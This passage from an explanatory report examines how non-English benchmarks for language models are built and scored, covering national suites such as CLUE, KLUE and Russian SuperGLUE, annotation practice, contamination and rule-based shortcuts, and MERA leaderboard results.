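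To check the labels, two AI experts independently sorted 100 questions, 25 of each type, into the four types. Romanou and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The paper's main text reports a kappa of 0.676 between people and GPT-5.5, with 76% of labels the same, which implies chance agreement of about 26%. The appendix instead reports those two figures for the two human experts, and a kappa of 0.727 between people and the model. In the appendix's more detailed account, the experts disagreed on 24 of the 100 questions, and GPT-5.5 matched them on about 90% of the 76 on which they agreed.

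The labels are therefore about as consistent as the experts, who find the types hard to tell apart. Random mislabelling would tend to make the types look more alike, so the true gap between region-anchored and region-embedded questions may be larger than 14.5 points.

The labeling could also exaggerate the gap. GPT-5.5 decided which facts are hard to find in English sources, and a model may judge a fact to be obscure because it doesn't know it. Low scores on region-embedded questions would then partly result from how those questions were defined. If the effect were peculiar to GPT-5.5, its own scores should fall the most, but they fell 13.6 points, slightly less than the average. Models trained on similar text may still find the same things obscure. Romanou and colleagues say the labels need checking against an independent measure of how widely documented a fact is, which they leave to later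 work.

### Who writes the questions?

Collecting exam questions is fairly cheap. INCLUDE-2.0 offered contributors of new data either money or co-authorship. The rate started at 50 cents per question and rose to 70 cents for larger contributions, with an extra 5 cents for exams transcribed by hand and a bonus of 5% or 10% for variety of subjects. A contributor who transcribed 1,000 questions on three subjects would earn 1,000 × (0.65 + 0.05) × 1.10 = $770. Even at the top rate of about 83 cents, including extras, the 170,000 or so new questions would cost around $140,000. That sum covers finding and cleaning existing questions, but not writing questions or having GPT-5.5 translate and label them.

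Finding qualified, available people is often the harder part. Myung and colleagues recruited annotators through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, where possible. In eight of their 16 countries and regions, including Algeria, Azerbaijan, Ethiopia and South Korea, they couldn't find enough people on such platforms and recruited annotators directly. For North Korea, they relied on a South Korean researcher who studies the North's language. The annotators in a country sometimes came from the same area, and most of the language experts were academics fluent in English, so even a native test may reflect only a narrow part of the population.

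Marivate (2026), in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, argues that the main limit on testing in African languages is now the supply of people who can judge model output. Researchers can build models for many languages at once, but someone still has to check the answers. When models wrote short answers, a program could do much of this by comparing them with reference answers. Judging whether a long answer is fluent, accurate and culturally appropriate takes deep knowledge of the language and its setting, and for many languages few people have both that knowledge and the time. Fewer than 80 of Africa's 2,144 languages appear in any language-processing benchmark, as do fewer than 25 of the more than 1,000 indigenous languages of the Americas.

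Marivate also argues that the field has treated the available annotators badly, with low or no pay and little say over what happens to the data. The paper is a narrative review by a participant in African-language research rather than a systematic count, and it gives no figures on typical pay. Researchers themselves created most of the 51 multilingual benchmarks that Uppadhyay and colleagues audited. Only 17 of the benchmarks disclosed what they paid annotators, and eight reported annotators' backgrounds, such as where they came from or how much education they had. Without knowing those backgrounds, a user can't tell whether the "correct" answer to a question about Hausa customs came from someone in a village in Northern Nigeria or at a university abroad.

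The proposed ways to make up for scarce expertise have drawbacks. Model judges need no annotators, but they are trained on the same uneven text as the models they grade and often miss local nuances. Volunteer campaigns can reach many languages. Aya collected instructions and answers in 65 languages, with contributors from over 100 countries. But volunteers drop out, and those who join are more likely to live abroad or have good internet access than the people most affected by the models.

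Another approach is item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. A question that every model answers correctly doesn't help compare them, so experts can focus on the few that separate models best. But the estimates require an initial set of annotated questions, which the least-resourced languages don't have.

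Marivate advises building one carefully checked dataset that a community owns and needs, instead of gathering millions of unchecked words. Uppadhyay and colleagues already see that the best-grounded datasets cover the fewest languages, and following this advice would widen that gap. TyDi QA, BLEnD and IndQA each cover between 11 and 13 languages, while Rajaee and colleagues used translation software to extend XNLI to 198. Sub-Saharan Africa has the highest share of natively written material of any region in the audit, and Europe and East Asia depend most on translation. The audit credits researchers who built tests specifically for African languages, which suggests that organised communities can partly make up for a language's lack of digital text.

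INCLUDE-2.0 comes closest to combining breadth with local sources, because it uses questions that exam boards had already written. But it can cover only languages used in exams, and some of those have very few questions. Persian has 24,102 and Slovak has 130, so a Slovak score could be off by as much as nine points in either direction by chance.

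## How is a general test suite for one language or region put together?

General test suites measure skills that exam questions, which test knowledge, don't cover, such as telling a complaint from a compliment, finding an answer in a document and noticing that two sentences contradict each other. GLUE and SuperGLUE combine tests of such skills in English, and researchers soon built equivalents for other languages. *FlauBERT* (Le, Vial and colleagues, 2019) introduced a French suite, FLUE, along with a new French model. *CLUE* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a Chinese suite, and a team at the Polish shopping site Allegro built *KLEJ* for Polish (Rybak, Mroczkowski and colleagues, 2020). Korean and Japanese suites followed in *KLUE* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2021) and *JGLUE* (Kurihara, Kawahara and Shibata, 2022).

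| Suite | Language | Year | Tasks at launch | Where the tasks came from | Tests translated from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUE | French | 2019 | 6 | Existing datasets | At least 2 |
| CLUE | Chinese | 2020 | 9 | 7 collected, 2 new | None |
| KLEJ | Polish | 2020 | 9 | 8 from existing data, 1 new | None |
| KLUE | Korean | 2021 | 8 | All new | None |
| JGLUE | Japanese | 2022 | 5 | All new, some using existing reviews and captions | None |

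Two more suites appeared in 2020. IndicGLUE covers several Indian languages, and *IndoNLU* (Wilie, Vincentio and colleagues, 2020) has 12 tasks for Indonesian. Wilie, Vincentio and colleagues describe Indonesian as the fourth most used language on the internet, but say a lack of data had slowed research on it.

### Choosing the tasks

GLUE is built from existing datasets, and KLEJ, by Rybak and colleagues, does much the same for Polish. To score all nine KLEJ tasks in a similar way, Rybak and colleagues had to reshape some of them. For example, software that finds names in text normally marks each name and labels it as a person, a place and so on. In KLEJ, the model only chooses which type of name a sentence contains, if any, and sentences with more than one type are left out. Rybak and colleagues consider this about as hard as the usual task, but it doesn't test whether a model can handle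 a sentence that names both a person and a city.

KLEJ also tests whether a skill carries over to new subjects. Models are trained to classify reviews of hotels and medical services, then tested on similar reviews and on reviews of products and universities. HerBERT, the KLEJ team's own Polish model, scored 89.2 on the familiar subjects and 76.3 on the new ones. XLM-17, a multilingual model, scored 86.3 and 70.6.

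To build a Chinese test suite, Xu and colleagues publicly called for tasks, as the SuperGLUE team had, and looked for ones that reflect features of the language. In one task, the model fills a blank in a passage by choosing among ten Chinese idioms. For inference, they did not use the Chinese part of XNLI because it is a translation. Instead, they used a new dataset for which university language students wrote sentences to pair with Chinese source texts.

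Linguists also wrote 514 sentence pairs for CLUE to find out what models get wrong. One pair is 小红很难过 ("Xiaohong is sad") and 小红很难看 ("Xiaohong is ugly"), which differ only in the last character. Two of the three models tested predicted that the first sentence implies the second. The best model got 61.5% of the pairs right. A test translated from English would be unlikely to include a pair like this, because the English words "sad" and "ugly" look nothing alike.

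### Reusing data in French, starting from scratch in Korean

Le and colleagues compiled FLUE from existing datasets. Three of its six tasks come from collections that cover several languages, which makes it easier to compare a French model with multilingual ones. One of the three uses French Amazon reviews of books, DVDs and music. The other two, XNLI and PAWS-X, are translated from English. In PAWS-X, the model judges whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing.

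Software translated the training data for half of FLUE's tasks: XNLI, PAWS-X and a task in which the model picks the right sense of an ambiguous noun. People translated the test items for XNLI and PAWS-X. Based on the sizes that Le and colleagues publish, translations make up at least a third of FLUE's test items and about 94% of its 1.3 million training examples.

The remaining tasks use French material. In one, the model works out the grammatical structure of sentences from the newspaper *Le Monde* that linguists had annotated by hand. Another covers 66 ambiguous verbs, with about 50 examples of each. Reusing such datasets saves a lot of work, but each has its own terms of use, which the suite's builders don't control.

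Park and colleagues decided against building a Korean test suite from existing datasets. Most of these datasets tested meaning and neglected grammar, and because different teams had made them separately, they were unlikely to cover a wide range of subjects and writing styles. Copyright was also an obstacle, since some datasets came with a ban on changing or sharing them, and researchers outside Korea often couldn't get them at all.

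The team therefore began with the raw text. It found 20 sources that were free of copyright, openly licensed or available by contract, and kept ten. Korean copyright law protects news articles but not their headlines, so the topic classification task uses headlines alone. Reading comprehension needs whole passages, so the team signed contracts with two publishers, *The Korea Economics Daily* and Acrofan. Park and colleagues present KLUE as free to use for any purpose, but people may use the newspaper's articles only for machine learning research.

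Three annotators independently labelled each headline with up to three of seven topics, or marked it as impossible to decide. One such undecidable headline was "Youngsoo Kim awards an appreciation plaque", which gives no clue about who Kim is or why there is a plaque. The team collected 70,000 headlines and kept about 63,000. Software and annotators also removed hateful or biased sentences and personal information from the suite's source texts. This makes the data safer to share, but it also means the suite can't be used to test how a model handles insults.

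Building a suite around Korean paid off in an experiment on how to split text into tokens. Korean attaches grammatical particles to nouns. In 조경현은, the name Kyunghyun Cho (조경현) carries the particle 은, which marks the topic of a sentence. A common splitting method produces 조경 and 현은, which joins the last syllable of the name to the particle. Park and colleagues developed a method that takes account of the boundaries between stems and particles and so keeps 은 separate. They then compared two models that differed only in the splitting method:

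| Task | Common method | Korean-specific method |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of a headline (macro-F1) | 83.4 | 83.4 |
| Inference (accuracy) | 82.1 | 81.6 |
| Finding names (F1 on whole names) | 68.8 | 84.8 |
| Reading comprehension (exact match) | 51.1 | 62.1 |
| Following a dialogue (all details correct) | 21.4 | 47.1 |

The two methods perform differently on KLUE tasks where the model must mark or produce the exact words. If KLUE had contained only classification tasks, they would have looked equally good.

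Korean models also did better than multilingual models of similar size on most tasks. In reading comprehension, the mid-sized KLUE-RoBERTa scored 68.7 on exact match, compared with 44.7 for multilingual BERT. FLUE, KLEJ and KLUE each introduced a model along with the test suite and reported that it generally did best. KLEJ's model, HerBERT, led XLM-17 by only 0.3 points, so independent results would be better evidence that a model for one language is worth building.

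### Who can see the answers?

Users upload their models' predictions to the CLUE website for scoring. The CLUE team marks a result as "certified" only if the model is public and the team can reproduce the score. Kurihara and colleagues initially published only JGLUE's training and development sets and planned to release the test set once a leaderboard was ready.

Park and colleagues put more weight on openness. KLUE's licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the data, so other researchers can correct mistakes or build a harder version. This also raises the risk of contamination, since freely copied test items can easily end up in a model's training data. The team searched its own models' training text for sentences from the benchmark and removed them, but other developers may not do the same.

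### How to combine the scores

CLUE and KLEJ use a macro-average, as GLUE does. Park and colleagues, who built KLUE, chose not to publish an average because they thought that mixing different kinds of scores would be highly misleading. In KLUE's dialogue task, for example, the model reads a conversation between a tourist in Seoul and a travel agent and keeps track of everything the tourist wants. One metric gives credit only if every detail is right, and another is an F1 score over the individual details. The largest KLUE-RoBERTa scored 50.2 on the first and 92.2 on the second. An average that included either score would look like a measure of the model's general ability in Korean.

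Rybak and colleagues tried to solve this by converting every task to a similar scale. In one KLEJ task, the model predicts how many stars, from one to five, a customer gave a product. The team rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, measured the average size of the error within each rating class, averaged the classes and subtracted the result from 1. A model that missed every rating by exactly one star would score 75 out of 100. Random guessing scores 56.9 on this task, but only 0.9 on judging how closely two sentences are related. A score of 57 is therefore about what guessing gets on the first task but far above chance on the second, although both tasks count equally towards the average.

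The choice of tasks also determines how much each skill counts toward the overall score. *COLE* (Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues, 2025), a newer French suite, averages 23 tasks. Seven are inference tests, so inference makes up 30% of the score. One of the seven has only 30 test items, while a task on classifying opinions as positive, negative or neutral has 63,190. One answer on the small test therefore moves the overall score as much as about 2,100 answers on the large one.

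The AI Language Proficiency Monitor dashboard uses min-max normalisation before averaging. For a raw score *x* on a task, the usual formula is

normalised score = (x − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Normalisation sets the best result on each task to 1 and the worst to 0, so tasks with different scales carry more comparable weight. But if those two results come from the models on the dashboard, adding a better model can lower the other models' normalised scores.

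### Suites that compare languages

XTREME and XGLUE, both from 2020, instead test how well a skill transfers between languages. According to *RussianSuperGLUE* (Shavrina, Fenogenova and colleagues, 2020), XTREME has nine tasks in 40 languages and XGLUE has 11 tasks in 19. Typically, a model learns a task from labelled English examples and then attempts it in another language, such as Russian or Swahili. This suits languages that have no labelled training data.

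These suites reveal much less about any one language. XTREME had five datasets for Russian and XGLUE had four, including a translated inference test and a task on writing news headlines. Almost half of XTREME's datasets were professional translations from English. A poor Russian score also doesn't show whether the model learned little Russian or failed to transfer what it learned in English. Shavrina and colleagues considered the tasks much easier than SuperGLUE's, which is one reason they built a separate Russian suite modeled on SuperGLUE.

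### Chat models and whole regions

The first suites were designed for models like BERT, which researchers train further on each task before testing. Chat models can attempt a task from instructions alone, so newer suites can omit training sets. This lets researchers test many more models, including closed ones available only through the developer's service. Xu and colleagues tested nine models on CLUE in 2020, while Beauchemin and colleagues tested 95 on COLE in 2025.

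COLE's overall scores ranged from 28.4% for the tiny SmolLM2 to 70.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The 23 best models were all closed. Qwen3-max, the best model that Beauchemin and colleagues count as open-weight, scored 49.1%. The hardest tasks included finding an answer in a passage, sorting out words with several meanings, and understanding regional French. The team works in Quebec, and four of its tasks concern Quebec French. In one of them, the model picks the definition of a local expression from ten options.

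COLE's scoring may explain part of the low scores. On the passage tasks, a chat model that replies in a complete sentence scores zero on exact match and gets only partial credit for overlapping words. In the original versions of such tests, models learned the expected format from thousands of examples.

COLE also uses more translation than FLUE does. At least eight of its 23 tests originated in English, and software translated two of them without the human work that went into XNLI. A suite with many tasks looks thorough, but some of those tasks may come from the English sources it was meant to replace.

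Other teams have built suites for whole regions. SEA-HELM covers Southeast Asia and EuroEval covers Europe. Pomerenke and colleagues describe two more, the European LLM Leaderboard and AfroBench. The European LLM Leaderboard uses translations of English tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag, and covers 21 languages, all of the European Union's official languages except Irish, Maltese and Croatian. AfroBench uses a wider mix, with nine datasets for understanding text, six for generating it, six for knowledge and question answering, and one for mathematics. Because these two suites measure quite different things, their average scores can't be compared.

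A regional suite has to keep up with new models, or its rankings soon go out of date. Pomerenke and colleagues' dashboard stays current by re-testing models daily, and it lets local developers ask to have their own models included. When the paper came out in 2025, Google's models scored highest.

The team asked four people, one each from industry, a smaller business, the public sector and a non-governmental organisation, to compare the dashboard with AfroBench, the European leaderboard and two others. The four liked its simplicity and its attention to languages outside Europe, but complained that it used only academic tests, which may not predict how well a product works in a given language. Four people can't represent all potential users, but their complaint applies to nearly every suite described here.

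### When a suite is solved or abandoned

Judging whether models have solved a test suite requires knowing how people score on it. The main results for KLEJ and KLUE list only models, so they don't allow this comparison. On CLUE, people averaged 85.1 and the best model averaged 74.9, and Xu and colleagues concluded that models had considerable room to improve.

The gap between people and the best model varies by task and is partly uncertain. On multiple-choice reading comprehension, people scored 96 and the best model 73.3, but on sorting app descriptions into 119 categories, people scored 66 and the best model 63. For tasks without published human scores, the team had three people label 100 items and took the majority answer. With so few items, a score of 66 could be off by about nine points either way. The three annotators individually scored 54, 80 and 50 on the app descriptions.

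The team's method for making the test harder may also have lowered the human score. For the app descriptions and a similar task on news titles, it trained a small model on three quarters of the data, then used the model to find and remove the easy items in the other quarter. These two tasks have the lowest human scores in the suite. Some of the remaining items were probably hard because they fit more than one category, as a headline about a technology company's profits would.

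When JGLUE was released, the best model already scored close to or above people on most of its datasets. Kurihara and colleagues write that it equalled or exceeded people on every dataset except the one on common sense. Their test scores support this for sentence similarity and reading comprehension, but people were still ahead of the best model on classifying reviews (99.0% against 96.5%) and on inference (91.7% against 90.2%). On the common-sense questions, such as what utensil you use to eat soup, people scored 98.8% and the best model 84.9%.

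Some of the models' success came from shortcuts. The team had asked crowdworkers to write sentences contradicting given image captions. People tend to fall into habits when they do this, which can leave annotation artefacts, accidental patterns that give away the answer. Kurihara and colleagues tested for these by hiding the first sentence of each pair, which should make the task impossible. On a selected subset, a Japanese BERT model still got 65.8% right, compared with 55.3% for always answering "neutral". A larger multilingual model got only 55.3%, so the shortcut didn't help every model. The reading comprehension task has the same weakness as SQuAD, because on average about 80% of a question's words also appear in the passage.

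Xu and colleagues expected models to reach human level on CLUE eventually. They proposed adding new tasks, or taking a model's size into account so that a small model could earn credit for performing nearly as well as a large one. Kurihara and colleagues suggested harder questions that require combining several facts. KLUE's open licence allows people outside the original team to make such changes.

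Beauchemin and colleagues justify replacing the French suite FLUE with COLE by saying that FLUE has too few kinds of task. They are right that it lacks question answering, idioms and judgements of grammar. They also list entailment, paraphrase detection and sentiment analysis as missing, but FLUE includes all three, as their own description of it a page later shows.

COLE keeps several of FLUE's datasets but sometimes changes the task. In FLUE, the model reads a sentence with an ambiguous verb and chooses the verb's meaning, while in COLE, according to Beauchemin and colleagues, it has to pick out the ambiguous word. Comparing the two scores directly would therefore not show how much French models had improved since 2019.

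A suite can also lose a task when someone else withdraws the data. JGLUE's review classification task uses the Japanese part of a collection of Amazon reviews in six languages, which Amazon now lists as deprecated and no longer hosts. For the development and test sets, ten people judged each of about 12,000 candidate reviews, and JGLUE kept only those on which at least seven agreed. These annotations are of little use without the review text, which Amazon controls.

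## What have the Russian suites shown in practice?

Russian has had a succession of general test suites since 2020. The first, Russian SuperGLUE, needed corrections within a year. MERA (Multimodal Evaluation for Russian-language Architectures) followed in 2023, and by September 2026 strong models scored so well on it that its organisers launched a new set of text tasks. On these suites, some models earned points without understanding the Russian, and others seem to have lost points because they gave their answers in the wrong form.

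### Nine tasks modelled on SuperGLUE

Shavrina and colleagues, most of them at the Russian bank Sberbank, wanted Russian tasks as close as possible to those in SuperGLUE. They translated three of their nine tests from English, built two by filtering Russian texts, and collected or converted the other four.

| Task | What the model does | Where the items came from |
|---|---|---|
| LiDiRus | Decides whether one sentence follows from another | Professional translation of SuperGLUE's diagnostic set |
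| PARus | Picks the likelier cause or effect of an event | Translation of an English test, with professional editing |
| RWSD | Decides whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | Translation of an English test |
| TERRa | Decides whether a statement follows from a text | Russian news and fiction, filtered by rules and corrected by hand |
| RCB | The same, with "contradiction" and "neutral" as further options | Russian web texts, filtered by rules and corrected by hand |
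| RUSSE | Decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | Conversion of an existing Russian dataset |
| MuSeRC | Marks each suggested answer to a question as true or false | Questions and answers by crowdworkers |
| RuCoS | Fills in a missing name in a sentence about a news story | Russian news articles, turned into questions by software |
| DaNetQA | Answers a yes/no question about a Wikipedia paragraph | Questions by crowdworkers, paired with paragraphs by software |

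For TERRa, the rules selected sentences in which a verb such as "wrote" or "thought" introduces a second clause. In one item, a post's author wrote in a comment that a sewer had burst, and the model must decide whether the author wrote about the sewer. Such items contain no translationese, but a few search rules can find only a narrow range of constructions.

RUSSE tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, a comparison that could easily be lost in translation. In one pair, *дорожка* is a strip of carpet that muffles footsteps in the first sentence, while in the second, two friends decide to have a drink *на дорожку*, "for the road".

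LiDiRus uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is calculated from the four possible outcomes of a yes/no question:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN count the correct "yes" and "no" answers, and FP and FN count the wrong ones. A perfect score is 1. A model that always gives the same answer gets 0, however unbalanced the test is. The other tasks use accuracy, F1 or exact match, and the total is a macro-average of the nine task scores.

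For the human baseline, the team hired workers on Toloka, a Russian crowdsourcing site. After a short training round, three to five workers answered each item, and the majority answer counted. People averaged 80.2 out of 100. RuBERT, a Russian version of BERT, averaged 54.6, and multilingual BERT averaged 54.2. A simple classifier based only on which words appear in the text, ignoring their order, scored 46.1, which is most of RuBERT's score.

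Because LiDiRus is a translation, the team could also compare multilingual BERT's results in Russian and English on the same sentence pairs. Its correlation score was about 0.15 in Russian and 0.20 in English. The model did better in English mostly on syntax, such as prepositional phrases, and better in Russian on some logical and semantic categories. Shavrina and colleagues concluded that the categories, which came from an English test, suited English better. A fair Russian diagnostic would need categories chosen for Russian.

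RuBERT's score of 89.4% on RUSSE looked too good, since people scored 74.7%. Shavrina and colleagues said that models solved the task at well above the human level.

### The first repair

A year later, the high RUSSE scores looked more like the result of a leak. *Russian SuperGLUE 1.1* (Fenogenova, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2021) reports that mBART, a multilingual model, reached almost 99% on the task, which tests word meaning. The team had built the RUSSE test set from one that was already public, and it suspected that this had exposed the answers. It did not prove that any model had trained on them, but a score so far above people's is hard to explain otherwise.

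The team fixed this by writing a new test. They dropped rare and outdated words, collected sentences from 2020 news sources, and checked the meanings by hand. People scored 80.5% on the resulting 18,892 items, and the best model scored 72.9%.

DaNetQA had a different fault. In the first version, 80% of the answers were "yes", so a model could score about 80% by always giving that answer. Multilingual BERT had led the models with 79.0% and RuBERT had scored 74.9%, so neither had shown that it could answer the questions. The team expanded the test set from 295 to 805 items and balanced the answers evenly. People then scored 91.5%, while no single model scored above 65.7%.

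The repairs to these two tasks alone would have lowered RuBERT's average by about 3 points. But RuBERT improved on the two reading tasks, MuSeRC and RuCoS, for which the team had corrected mistakes and added items. Its average therefore fell only from 54.6 to 52.1. Multilingual BERT fell from 54.2 to 49.5, while the human average rose slightly to 81.1. The averages hide most of what changed, including a 17-point drop in RuBERT's RUSSE score.

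Version 1.1 also measured each model's speed and memory use. RuBERT processed PARus items almost eight times as fast as Sber's larger ruGPT-3 Large, used about a third of the memory, and had a higher average score. Fenogenova and colleagues found no conflict between speed and quality in this first comparison. That probably reflects the models they measured more than a general pattern, since the largest models on the leaderboard had no speed results.

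### How far simple rules can go

The revision left other shortcuts in place. In *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Rule-Based Heuristics in Solving Russian SuperGLUE Tasks*, Iazykova, Bystrova and colleagues (2021) tested what score a program could reach on the revised version, 1.1, without a language model. They read through the training data, wrote simple rules based on patterns that went with particular answers, checked the rules on separate validation data, and submitted them to the leaderboard. Where no rule applied, the program used a trivial strategy such as choosing the most common answer.

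These are the results on version 1.1. Golden Transformer was the best system on the leaderboard, a combination of several models.

| Task | People | Golden Transformer | RuBERT | Hand-written rules | Always the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDiRus | 62.6 | 0.0 | 19.1 | 14.7 | 0.0 |
| RCB | 69.1 | 47.6 | 41.5 | 41.9 | 35.1 |
| PARus | 98.2 | 90.8 | 57.4 | 47.8 | 49.8 |
| MuSeRC | 61.3 | 88.0 | 51.8 | 45.4 | 0.0 |
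| TERRa | 92.0 | 87.1 | 64.2 | 54.9 | 51.3 |
| RUSSE | 80.5 | 58.7 | 72.6 | 59.5 | 58.7 |
| RWSD | 84.0 | 54.5 | 66.9 | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| DaNetQA | 91.5 | 91.7 | 63.9 | 64.2 | 50.3 |
| RuCoS | 91.0 | 92.2 | 31.7 | 25.9 | 24.9 |
| Average | 81.1 | 67.9 | 52.1 | 46.8 | 37.4 |

The rules averaged 46.8, the same as ruGPT-3 Medium and above ruGPT-3 Small's 43.8. They came within about 3 points of multilingual BERT.

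#### Counting words

One rule for RCB looks only at the length of the statement and answers "neutral" if it has five, six or seven words. In one item, the narrator notices a man and thinks he might be a local sports boss. The statement to judge is "It was the local sports boss", which is five words in Russian. The right label is "neutral" because the narrator only thought so. A reader has to notice that uncertainty to label the item correctly, but the rule gets it right from the word count alone.

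The rule applied to 34% of the 220 validation items (about 75) and was right on 70% of those (about 52). "Neutral" was the most common label, at 52.7%, so choosing it for 75 random items would give about 39 correct answers. Using the statement's length therefore gave about 13 more correct answers. Other length rules did much worse, and one that predicted "contradiction" was right only 23% of the time.

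#### Matching words

The second rule, for MuSeRC, marks a suggested answer false if it shares no lemmas (dictionary forms of words) with the passage. It applied to only 9.9% of the validation answers but was right on 89.1% of those, while 55.6% of all answers were false. This annotation artefact probably arises because people who write wrong answers tend to use words from outside the passage.

The rule does not cover wrong answers that reuse the passage's words. One passage reports that the Russian women's biathlon team won by 0.3 seconds, and the question asks for the margin. The suggested answers are "only by 0.3 seconds", "by 0.3 seconds", "by a second" and "by 0.5 seconds". All four contain the lemma for "second". A companion rule marks an answer true if all its lemmas are in the passage. It accepts the two correct answers but also "by a second", since both *на* ("by") and *секунда* ("second")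 occur there. Exact match gives no credit for a question with even one such mistake, which is why the rules scored 67.1 on F1 for MuSeRC but only 23.7 on exact match.

#### Models that gave one answer

On RWSD, Iazykova and colleagues found no rule that beat always answering "false". They also found that six of the nine models on the leaderboard had scored exactly 66.9%, or 103 of the 154 test items. Since "false" is the correct answer to exactly 103 items, those six models almost certainly gave that answer every time. The other three models varied their answers and scored lower.

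Only 51% of the training items were "false", so the models could hardly have learned the imbalance from them. They had probably failed to learn the task and settled on one label, which happened to suit the test set. Golden Transformer, the best system on the leaderboard, also scored exactly what a constant answer would earn on two other tasks, with 58.7 on RUSSE and 0.0 on LiDiRus. It had apparently learned neither, but this was not visible in its average score.

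#### What the rules prove

A rule-based program can match a model's score without solving the items in the same way. Iazykova and colleagues acknowledge having no direct proof that the models used such patterns in Russian, though earlier work had found that models did so in English. They suggest checking whether the rules and the models get the same items right, which would settle much of the question.

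The rules did no better than guessing on PARus and barely beat the trivial baseline on RuCoS, so Golden Transformer's high scores on these two tasks are better evidence of ability. Some of that ability may have come from English, because its makers used automatic translation.

Iazykova and colleagues blame crowdwork, since people paid by the task look for the quickest way to finish. This explanation fits MuSeRC, whose answers crowdworkers wrote, but not RCB, whose sentences came from existing Russian texts. Filtering real text can apparently leave patterns too. They advise balancing the labels, removing the most obvious cues, and publishing trivial baselines on the leaderboard next to the models' scores.

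### MERA starts again

Two more Russian benchmarks appeared in 2022. TAPE tests reasoning and knowledge, giving models a few examples instead of a large training set, and RuCoLA tests whether a model can tell acceptable Russian sentences from unacceptable ones. Chat models improved quickly, and by 2024 the best RuCoLA scores were close to human scores. Models had also outscored the average person on a growing number of Russian SuperGLUE tasks.

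MERA was the response of the AI Alliance Russia, a group of companies and universities. *MERA* (Fenogenova, Chervyakov and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, which had 21 tasks covering ten skills, from common sense and mathematics to computer code. Ten tasks were new, five came from TAPE, and three came from Russian SuperGLUE (PARus, RCB and RWSD). The team adapted the other three from other sources, including Russia's school-leaving exam. Four tasks test ethics, for example by asking whether a remark is hateful. They do not count towards the total score, because the team found no agreed standard for the right answers.

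Several of MERA's rules address the failures of its predecessor. The organisers keep the answers to all 17 ranked tasks private and bar developers from training on the test data. For some tasks, such as the Russian version of MMLU, they adapted only the public data and made a new test set. Developers run the tests with MERA's code and upload the outputs, and experts check the logs before a score becomes public.

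MERA also fixes the wording of the prompts, because phrasing can change a model's score considerably. People wrote several instructions for each task, and the team distributed them evenly across the items. Every model therefore gets the same instruction for the same question, and developers can't search for a phrasing that favors one model.

For multiple-choice and classification tasks, the original code calculated the probability that the model gave to each possible answer and took the most probable one, so a misplaced comma could not lower the score. For the other tasks, the model wrote out its answer. The code averaged the metrics within any task that had several, then averaged the 17 task scores with equal weight.

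The team tested 19 openly available or older commercial models. These are some of their results:

| | Total | Simple arithmetic | Russian MMLU | School-leaving exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.7 | 100.0 | 89.0 | 70.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.0 | 95.0 | 67.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 36.8 | 91.1 | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| ruGPT-3.5 13B | 20.8 | 2.9 | 24.6 | 2.5 |
| Random guessing | 20.5 | 0.0 | 25.8 | 6.4 |

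Guessing scores 20.5 because many tasks offer two or four options, so a total of 40.0 is only 19.5 points above chance, compared with 68.2 points for a total of 88.7. The models trained only on Russian all scored between 19.0 and 20.8, about the same as guessing.

The results don't show that Russian-only models understand Russian worse than foreign ones, because none of the models in the table was instruction-tuned, meaning trained to carry out requests. Such a model continues a text, so it may well follow an exam question with another question. This would explain why all the models scored below random guessing on the school-leaving exam, where they had to write answers without seeing a solved example.

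The choice of tasks also matters. Mistral's total is 19.2 points above ruGPT-3.5's, but three arithmetic tasks that require very little Russian account for 9.4 of those points, or about half. The gap is therefore weak evidence of which model reads or writes Russian better. The comparison does show that Mistral and Llama 2 were better at picking up a task from a few examples. Size was not the reason, since ruGPT-3.5 has as many parameters as the larger Llama.

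### From 40 to 82

In September 2024 the organisers released version 1.2, with 15 ranked tasks and eight public ones. According to the AI Alliance (2024), the new version could also test models through their developers' online services and added results for dozens of models, including some from OpenAI. The first version needed the probabilities that a model assigns to the text it reads, which OpenAI's service didn't provide for ChatGPT or GPT-4. MERA has supported only version 1.2 since then, so scores from the 2024 paper can't be compared with those on the later leaderboard.

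OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 82.1 and ranked sixth in April 2026, according to MERA's results page *GPT-5.4* (2026). It beat the human baseline on at least eight of the 15 ranked tasks. On one of these, RWSD, it scored 95.0%, while the best model of 2021 had done no better than answering "false" every time.

GPT-5.4 also scored zero on ruCodeEval, a task in which the model completes a Python function. The total is a plain average, so this zero lowered it by almost 6 points. The other 14 tasks average 87.9. The results page gives no explanation for the zero, but the most likely one is the format. MERA's instructions require the model to start writing code immediately, indented as a continuation of the given function. If a chat model rewrites the function from the top or adds an introductory line, its code can fail to run even when it is otherwise good.

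Another MERA leaderboard, MERA Code, supports this guess. It tests programming on 11 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.2 overall, according to MERA's results page *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), and the Russian model GigaChat 2 Max scored 34.6, according to MERA's results page *GigaChat 2 Max* (2025). Claude did better on nine tasks by their first listed metric. It did worse on ruCodeEval, where it solved 24.5% of the problems on the first attempt against GigaChat's 53.7%, and on ruHumanEval, which has the same kind of problem. GPT-5.4 scored about 1% on ruHumanEval. Since Claude is better than GigaChat at writing tests and finding errors, it is unlikely to be half as good at finishing a short function.

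Sber, which makes GigaChat, also helps to build MERA. This could raise suspicion, but GigaChat has not done especially well on the main leaderboard. GigaChat 2 Pro, which Sber submitted in March 2025, ranked ninth with 64.9, according to MERA's results page *GigaChat 2 Pro* (2025). A year later, the much larger GigaChat-3.1-Ultra scored 71.2 but ranked only 22nd because other models had improved faster than Sber's, according to the results page *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026).

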